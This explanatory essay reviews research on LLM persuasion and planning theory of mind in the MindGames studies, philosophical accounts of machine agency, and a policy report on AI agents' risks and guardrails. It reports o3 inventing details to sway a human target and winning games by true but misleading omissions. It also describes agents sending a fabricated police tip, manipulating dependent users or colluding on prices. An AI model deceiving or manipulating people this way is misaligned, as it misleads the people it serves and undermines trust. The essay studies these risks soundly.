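Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. Psychologists often test it with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and while she is gone someone moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the basket" seems to understand that Sally has a false belief.

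Language models often answer such questions correctly, but anyone could do so without attributing a belief to Sally, by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Other researchers have found that small changes to the story can make models fail. The test also leaves out much of what people use theory of mind for, because the child only watches Sally and never has to interact with her.

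Moore's group takes the term *planning* theory of mind from the psychologists Ho, Saxe and Cushman. It is the ability to work out what another person knows and wants, and to use this to plan how to change what they do. If you want a friend to go vegan, for example, it helps to find out first whether she cares about animals or the environment, and how much time she spends cooking.

### How the game works

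*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game, which is called MindGames. A persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three attributes, so there are nine facts about the three proposals. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five.

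One scenario is about policy on large language models. The table below is based on an example from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), with illustrative values for the facts the target already has. The target's score for a proposal rises by one for each increase and falls by one for each decrease. The four facts the target lacks are in bold.

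| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Score at first | After two disclosures | With all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | **increase** | no effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | no effect | **increase** | **increase** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | **decrease** | increase | no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants A, but the target starts out favouring C. To win, the persuader has to say that A increases development speed and that C decreases safety. Either fact alone produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. A persuader who discloses everything loses, because B then has the highest score. The researchers built every game so that the persuader can't win by only praising its own proposal or by telling the whole truth.

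In the first experiments, the target was a simple bot that always chose whichever proposal scored highest on the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and accepted every disclosure as true. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it.

In "revealed" games the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In "hidden" games the persuader has to ask the target for that information.

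Since there are three proposals, one might expect a persuader to win a third of the games by luck. The real figure is much lower. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two give away the rival proposal, and five make no difference. Suppose a persuader discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some. There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences, and $7^n$ of them avoid both damaging facts. Of those, $6^n$ leave out the first needed fact and $6^n$ leave out the second. Subtracting both groups removes the $5^n$ sequences that leave out both facts twice, so they have to be added back once. The persuader therefore wins with probability

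$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

This is highest at six disclosures, where 39,962 of the 531,441 sequences (7.5%) win. The formula is slightly strict, since in the table a single fact about B only produces a tie with A. The researchers used a more generous 10% as chance in the games against the bot, and 7.5% in later experiments.

### Against the bot, people asked and models told

In 2025 Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. People won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference that wasn't significant. Some people won every game, while others won none. o1-preview won 78% of revealed games.

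The paper's figures for o1-preview's score in hidden games are inconsistent. People scored 11 percentage points higher than the model, which implies that it scored 18%, but the model scored 68 points higher in revealed games than in hidden ones, which implies 10%. Either way, it did significantly worse than people and not significantly better than chance in hidden games.

The conversations suggest why. In the first message of a hidden game, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, while people disclosed 0.5. People also asked more questions, and their win rate rose from zero after one message to 29% after eight. The models tested did about as well after one message as after eight.

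The researchers also tried changing the instructions, with 20 games for each version. A hint that the persuader might ask about preferences didn't help o1-preview much. It won 60% of games when they first showed it a successful game, and 80% when they replaced free conversation with a menu of possible questions and disclosures, about the same as in revealed games. So o1-preview could use the answers to good questions, but it rarely asked them unless the format of the game prompted it to. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. That is reasonable, but a failure to ask is easier to fix than an inability to use the answers.

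### With people as targets, the model caught up

The 2026 paper repeats the test with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and adds two experiments with people as the targets. In one, the researchers assigned the targets values to role-play, such as liking safety and disliking development speed, and paid them for choosing well by those values. In the other, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The paper reuses the 2025 figures for people trying to persuade the bot.

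| Target | Persuader | Hidden games won | Revealed games won | Questions per hidden game | Facts disclosed per hidden game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People, assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People, assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People, own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People, own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

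Against the bot, people did significantly better than o3 in hidden games but significantly worse in revealed ones. In hidden games, o3's 6% is about what the formula predicts for someone who discloses five facts at random.

When the targets were people, o3 did better than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only in revealed games. Its leads of 17 and 6 points in hidden games could be random variation. Still, o3 clearly did far better than chance in hidden games, while asking roughly one question every two games.

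Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. To check this, they worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but the same messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that people, unlike the bot, volunteer what they want, so the persuader doesn't have to ask. But this can't explain everything, because a persuader who made good use of what people volunteered would have convinced the bot too. Some people may also have been willing to switch in a tie, which the bot never did. And o3 argued about what people should want. In a game about school lunches, one target liked a proposal because it gave students more choice. o3 replied that too many options lead children to waste food, and the target switched to o3's proposal.

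People chose at least as well as the bot would have. With assigned values, they chose the same proposal as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one 19% of the time.

### How much this says about o3

Human persuaders' messages would also have convinced the bot in only 2% of hidden games with assigned values. This doesn't show that people lack theory of mind, because they showed in the first experiment that they could use it and apparently didn't need it with a cooperative partner. So the evidence against o3 comes almost entirely from its hidden games against the bot.

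Moore and colleagues think that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 may rely on associations between situations and strategies that tend to work. They accept that o3's scores can't establish this. Perhaps o3 is bad at planning over several steps or at keeping track of who knows what. It may also do badly with the bot because it learned from human conversation, in which people rarely withhold relevant information until someone asks for it. The results of the menu experiment fit these explanations at least as well as the one based on associations, though that experiment tested the earlier model.

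They also suggest that o3 succeeded with people by flooding them with information, though their data gives this little support. After controlling for who the persuader was, they found no significant link between the number of different facts disclosed and success, and when values were assigned, longer messages were associated with less success.

The experiments with people are also small. The researchers planned 200 games per condition, lowered this to 100, and ended up with between 18 and 62. Most of the loss came from dropping games in which the target's initial choice didn't fit their values. Dropping these games makes sense when the values are assigned, since the target may have misunderstood the task, but when the values come from a survey, the survey may have measured them incorrectly.

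The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18, after the researchers excluded 65 of 83 games. With those games included, o3 no longer did significantly better in revealed games than in hidden ones, but it now did significantly better than human persuaders in both. The evidence that o3 persuades at least as well as an ordinary person is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gains a lot from seeing the person's values.

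### Newer models and larger studies

OpenAI has since replaced o3, and newer models do better on a related test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving characters and objects between rooms. For instance, to make Sally believe that a marble is still in the basket, the model has to get her out of the room before moving the marble. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to do better than the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in just under half of the tasks that involved false beliefs.

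This shows that at least one newer model can plan around what others will believe. It doesn't show that the model would have won the hidden games, because the characters do as they are told and the task states which beliefs to produce, so the model doesn't have to discover what a character wants. Slater and colleagues also found that the setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, affected the models' success more than people's, which may mean that the models rely more on associations with particular words.

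Much larger studies of political persuasion suggest that knowing about the person makes a model only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Some models received information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were trained on personal data. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

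Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more. The average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, this instruction made Claude models more persuasive and GPT models much less persuasive. It cut GPT-5's average effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers didn't change minds more, but those in which the model urged some action, such as calling a state representative, did. The causation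 in that last result may be reversed, since a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute and wasn't interactive, so the study partly compares a conversation with an advertisement. MindGames is a much smaller study, but its comparison is fairer because its human persuaders could also talk with their targets.

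So models can persuade people quite well while knowing little about them. This matters if manipulation is defined as exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, because a model can exploit a weakness that most people share without learning anything specific about the person.

### Can true statements mislead?

Neither MindGames paper discusses the ethics of the winning strategy. Judging the strategy by Cibralic's test of information quality therefore requires an inference beyond the papers, and the result depends on what the target expects from the persuader.

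When it talked to people, o3 sometimes failed the test by inventing details. When one target asked how an ocean-energy proposal would help marine life, o3 answered that 2% of the project's revenue would go to restoring kelp beds and coral, and the target chose the proposal. The game specified only whether each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect the health of marine ecosystems.

The bot is a harder case, because only the game's true facts can change its choice. In the table, the winning persuader says that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Both statements are true, and the bot draws the right conclusion from the facts it has. But with all the facts it would have chosen B, and the persuader wins only by saying nothing about B.

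One could say that this isn't misleading, because the bot has no false belief about any of the nine facts. Lawyers and job applicants also leave out what would hurt their case, and we don't usually call that deception. The persuader even leaves the target better off, because with all the facts counted, A scores one and C, the original choice, scores zero.

But we expect lawyers to be one-sided, and can allow for it by listening to the other side. If a financial adviser compares three funds and mentions nothing good about the second, a client will reasonably conclude that there is little good to say about it. If the adviser knows that the second fund would suit the client best, the adviser has misled the client, even if the client ends up with a better fund than the old one. The bot can't be misled in this way because it draws no conclusions from silence.

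People do draw such conclusions, and the experiment encouraged them to. Human targets were told to listen to the other player to help make their choice, which makes that player sound like an adviser, but the persuader was told to win them over. For a person in the target's position, the two statements about A and C are misleading, and they fail Cibralic's test even though both are true. The persuader could avoid this without disclosing everything. Saying "I'm arguing for A" would give the target a reason to ask about B.

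## Can a machine be an agent, and what should governments do about AI agents?

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments could only talk. Companies now also sell AI systems they call "agents", which can run code, send emails and buy things. In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to, and we usually expect agents to answer for what they do. Cibralic and James Mattingly have written a theory of when a machine counts as an agent in this philosophical sense. Cibralic also co-wrote a policy report about commercial agents.

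### The argument about representation

Throwing a glass at a wall is an action, while knocking it off a table when you trip is an accident. A common explanation of the difference is that you threw the glass intentionally. You wanted something, believed that throwing the glass would get it, and moved your arm for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers for some time rarely used the word "agency", and when they did, they usually meant the capacity to act intentionally.

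Beliefs and desires are mental representations, states of mind that stand for how things are or how someone would like them to be. From there it is a short step to denying that machines can be agents:

1. An agent acts only when representations guide what it does.
2. Representations are mental.
3. AI systems have no minds.
4. So AI systems are not agents.

In their 2022 paper *Machine agency and representation*, Cibralic and Mattingly call this kind of reasoning "badly misguided". They accept that the first premise may have some merit, but reject the second. They argue that existing accounts of mental representation are too demanding because they include features we don't need to explain why an agent acted as it did. Their own account keeps only the features needed for that explanation, and it doesn't require representations to be mental. So even if the third premise is true, a machine without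 a mind could still have representations and act on them.

Their simplest example is a thermostat. They say representation is whatever the thermostat does with its thermometer, and what it does is tend to act for as long as the reading is outside a set range. Suppose the heating should come on below 19 degrees. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the heating stays off even in a freezing room. We can explain this without mentioning a mind, but we have to say that something inside the device stood for the room's temperature, was wrong, and guided what the device did.

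Cibralic and Mattingly think this is enough to say that AI systems act, that their actions are their own, and that they can be responsible. The thermostat example may illustrate what "their own" could mean. The thermostat turns the heating on when a low reading starts it, but not when you switch it on by hand.

### Agency without a mind

In their student textbook *Machine Agency*, Cibralic and Mattingly (2025) ask how agency differs from mindedness, consciousness and intelligence. They first discuss debates about machine minds, then present a "minimalist theory" of agency and devote a chapter to how computers could implement it. They end with separate chapters on responsibility and moral status.

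Something can have one of these properties without having all of them. Someone who is awake but completely paralysed is conscious but can do very little. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins solves a problem that takes people great intelligence, but it only returns an answer. On the minimal account, a thermostat acts, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious or intelligent. So a chatbot that feels nothing could still be an agent, and being an agent wouldn't be enough to make switching it off wrong.

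*A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* explains that most theories define agency as a capacity that only individual human beings have, although some philosophers have extended agency to states and companies. Cibralic and Mattingly also treat agency as a capacity, but one that very simple machines can have.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

Their standard may be too easy to meet. A toilet cistern has a float that rises with the water and shuts the valve at the right level. If a thermostat's use of a thermometer counts as representation, so does the cistern's use of its float, and we learn little about AI from a category that includes cisterns.

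Cibralic and Mattingly could accept that cisterns are agents of a very simple kind, or they could say that an agent needs more than representation. Either reply is adequate for an account of action but not for an account of responsibility, because nobody thinks a thermostat is responsible for burst pipes. Responsibility must require something more than acting, and the thermostat example doesn't show what that is.

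Other philosophers, such as Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, require more of an agent. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* summarises their view, which counts artificial systems as agents insofar as they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn from experience, so it would do badly on adaptability. The same survey describes sceptics who think that language models only simulate assertion and intention. That objection is weaker against Cibralic and Mattingly than it seems, because it assumes that agency requires real mental states, which they deny.

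Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), proposes a different requirement, that an agent shouldn't keep undermining itself. A person at a buffet who wants both food and their friends' respect has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. Someone who gave up respect for a third helping, and then gave up food to win the respect back, would end up with little of either. Theories that attribute goals based on a system's behaviour already require this coherence, because they do so only where the behaviour forms a pattern. Theories that attribute goals based on real representations inside the system don't require it, and Shea thinks they should.

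Shea doesn't mention Cibralic and Mattingly in his summary of the paper, but his point seems to apply to them, because a thermometer is a real part of a thermostat. A single thermostat has one goal, so it can't work against itself. But if a house has two, one that heats whenever the temperature is below 22 degrees and one that cools whenever it is above 20, both run at 21 degrees. Each thermostat represents the temperature and acts on it, yet it would be odd to call the house an agent with a view about how warm it should be.

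A complex AI system may be more like the house than the thermostat. It may have to follow its developer's rules and its user's request while reading web pages that contain other instructions. Shea thinks such systems need more machinery for coherence as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. Cibralic and Mattingly could therefore add his requirement to their account without giving up the claim that representations needn't be mental.

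### Who answers for what a machine does?

Suppose a hospital's AI system has learned from thousands of past cases and gives a patient the wrong dose. The doctors couldn't have predicted it, the programmers never wrote the rule the system followed, and the system isn't a person. This is the responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control over the machine to be properly answerable for what it did. Cibralic and Mattingly distinguish *finding* an agent responsible from *holding* it responsible. They think we can't resolve the gap until we are clear about which agent is in fact responsible.

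When a toddler pours juice into a visitor's laptop, the toddler did it, but the parents pay. The example also shows that "responsible" is ambiguous. If it means only that the toddler did it, a machine can easily be responsible, but the gap remains, because the problem was who should answer for the harm. If it means that the toddler deserves blame, finding a machine responsible would fill the gap, but having a state that works like a thermometer is not nearly enough to deserve blame.

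*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing two kinds of agency. A machine can have artificial agency, meaning behaviour that looks goal-directed and comes from programmed or trained objectives. Moral agency also requires an understanding of norms and the ability to be held to account. Machines lack these, so responsibility belongs to the people who design them and delegate tasks to them. This alone doesn't answer the worry about control, since the doctors and programmers in the hospital had too little of it.

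The law on wild animals addresses that worry. The owner of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. We can say that the tiger did it and still make the owner pay, because the owner chose to keep a tiger. This fits well with the distinction between finding and holding, and we don't have to claim that tigers or machines deserve blame.

Telling people that the machine did it is politically dangerous. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are "agentic", because this can move blame from the company to an opaque neural network. Cibralic and Mattingly could reply that this confuses finding that a machine is an agent with holding it responsible. They would be right, but a company's lawyers may still encourage the confusion.

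### What the policy report means by "agent"

The policy report *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* came out of a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in May 2024. Cibralic was not one of the five organisers, but her CV lists a talk at CSET that month on "cross-cutting issues" in agentic AI. The report combines the views of people from AI companies, government, universities and law schools, so its conclusions aren't specifically hers.

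Toner and colleagues don't try to draw a line between agents and other systems. They describe four properties that make a system more agentic:

- **Goal complexity.** The system pursues long-term goals, or several different ones, instead of single well-defined tasks.
- **Environment complexity.** It can work in open-ended settings where it is hard to predict what will happen next.
- **Independent planning and adaptation.** It makes its own plan and changes it when circumstances change.
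- **Direct action.** It does things itself instead of advising a person who then does them.

A chatbot that advises a hacker is low on direct action, because nothing happens until the hacker follows the advice. A program that wins a staged hacking contest is more agentic, and one that plans and carries out a real intrusion is high on all four. An assistant that books flights is less agentic than an AI system that runs a factory, which is less agentic than one that runs a whole company.

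Toner and colleagues say they are describing a loose category of commercial systems, not settling the philosophical debate about agency, where they note that representation often separates agents from everything else. Neither their approach nor Cibralic and Mattingly's requires us to show that a machine is conscious before calling it an agent. Cibralic and Mattingly ask what guides a system from the inside, whereas the CSET group asks how much it can do and with how little help. A thermostat has the internal guidance that Cibralic and Mattingly look for. It would rank near the bottom of the CSET group's scale because, although it acts directly, it has one goal, takes a single reading and makes no plan.

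The bigger difference is whether calling something an agent implies that it is morally responsible. IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, warns that computer scientists often use "agent" without this implication, while philosophers typically mean a member of a moral and political community, and that public discussion shifts between the two meanings. Being more agentic in the CSET sense doesn't make a system more blameworthy, but it does give governments more reason to watch it.

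Direct action is an awkward test for systems that persuade. If a chatbot persuades a thousand people to move their savings, it has taken no direct action, because each person made the transfer themselves. Toner and colleagues note a similar problem, that an online agent could affect the physical world by hiring people, without controlling a robot. A system that persuades well may have larger effects than an assistant that can act directly, for example by ordering lunch.

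### How the agents of 2024 worked

The agents of 2024 were mostly language models inside a layer of software called scaffolding. The scaffolding sent the model a prompt, turned its reply into a command for a web browser or another program, and fed the result back to the model. This loop repeated until the agent reached its goal or, more often, got stuck. At the workshop, participants asked one agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

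Agents struggled with long tasks partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and can't correct its mistakes, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time, so a small improvement in reliability makes a large difference to long tasks.

Toner and colleagues called the agents of the time rudimentary and not particularly useful, but that description is out of date. The workshop participants expected agents to spread first in fields such as software engineering, where developers can quickly collect data on an agent's performance and use it for training. They also expected early use in customer support, where a customer can rate the agent within minutes.

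The more an agent can do, the more harm it can cause. Suppose a company tests an agent on the live internet by asking it to look into an unsolved murder, and the agent sends a made-up tip to a police website. A chatbot that made up the same tip could only have told it to the tester.

### Risks, including manipulation

The CSET group expected agents to make businesses more productive and help individual users. It thought the market would deliver most of these benefits without government help, so the workshop concentrated on harms. Agents might fail in ways their developers could neither prevent nor explain, or help unskilled criminals carry out cyberattacks. They might also collect intimate data, collude with each other on prices, and replace workers.

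Toner and colleagues discuss manipulation in connection with dependency. People who stop doing a task themselves come to rely on the agent that does it for them, especially if they feel a personal connection to it. This reliance makes them vulnerable to the agent and, through it, to the company that provides it. Websites already use misleading designs to get people to sign up for subscriptions or share data. Toner and colleagues think trusted agents could greatly expand this kind of manipulation and make it harder to detect, because it would happen in private conversations rather than on public web pages.

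This covers the honest companion app, which Cibralic's two factors miss because the problem there is the relationship. Moore and colleagues found that o3 could persuade people without working out what they wanted, which suggests that an agent may not need much of the data that worries privacy advocates.

### Measurement and guardrails

The first recommendation is better measurement. Testers learn little about an agent that acts on other systems by testing only its language model, so they need realistic simulated environments. Without them, Toner and colleagues warned, people would discover what agents can do by seeing them act in the real world. A tester who gave the agent a mock police website would have learned about the false tip without misleading any detectives.

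They also want data on the wider effects of agents, just as environmental agencies monitor rivers as well as factories. The data would cover layoffs in industries exposed to agents, the share of web traffic from agents, and how far AI companies use agents to automate their own research.

The technical proposals serve several aims that partly conflict. Developers could make agents visible by requiring them to identify themselves as AI, giving each one a unique identifier, monitoring them in real time and logging their actions. They could keep agents under control by making them easy to interrupt, making their actions reversible where possible, and requiring proof of authorisation for certain actions. But logs that help investigators reconstruct an accident also record private information about the user, and an agent that asks for approval at every step saves the user little time.

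The false police tip shows why no single measure is enough. Nobody can fully undo a tip once a detective has read it, and a log helps only if somebody checks it in time. For an action like this, asking a person first is probably worth the delay. Toner and colleagues suggest limiting the delay by building agents that can identify which of their actions are irreversible and request review only for those.

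The conflict is sharper for manipulation. A rule that agents must identify themselves as AI would address one form of speaker-identity deception, but the companion app already does this. To detect the app's manipulation, someone would have to read its conversations with lonely people, which those people would very much want to keep private.

### What the law can do without a theory of mind

Suppose you tell an AI agent to sell your car, and it invents a clean accident record. Fraud generally requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. You didn't know what the agent had said, and neither did its developer. If a court decides that machines have no mental states, perhaps nobody committed fraud, although the buyer has lost as much money as if you had lied yourself.

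Toner and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work. If an AI agent can't have the state of mind that the wrong requires, there may be no wrong for which its user or developer can be vicariously liable. Judges might therefore attribute a mental state to the agent, as they already do with companies. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, defend a similar approach. They argue that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply described what goes on in someone's head.

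Like Cibralic and Mattingly, Gervais and Nay remove the mental element from a concept that seemed to depend on it. But a judge can impute intent to a machine as a legal fiction, without believing that anything inside it represents the car, while Cibralic and Mattingly need that representation to be real.

Timaite and Castelle worry that calling a machine an agent may help a company escape blame, but the car also shows that it can have the opposite effect. Under vicarious liability, it may be what makes the company liable. The result depends on the rule that connects the agent's act to a person. Strict liability, the rule for tigers, doesn't require anyone to establish a state of mind, and product liability works in a similar way for manufacturing defects. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Here the industry's own safety commitments could acquire legal force, because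 juries compare a defendant with what is normal in the trade.

The eighteen authors disagree on the approach. One of them has argued that the law of principals and agents suits AI, and another has expressed reservations. For the near term, they recommend better measurement and further work on guardrails and legal doctrine rather than a particular statute. They argue that liability need not slow innovation, since making credit card companies liable for fraud led them to build safer cards.

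Liability is least promising for manipulation. In agency law the user would normally be the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, but when an agent manipulates its own user, the principal is the victim. Workshop participants suggested recognising several principals, including the developers of the app and the model, though their wishes may conflict. Tort law is also poorly suited to emotional harm, purely financial harm, and small losses spread across many people. For example, if a million users each paid for a subscription they didn't really want, few would sue.
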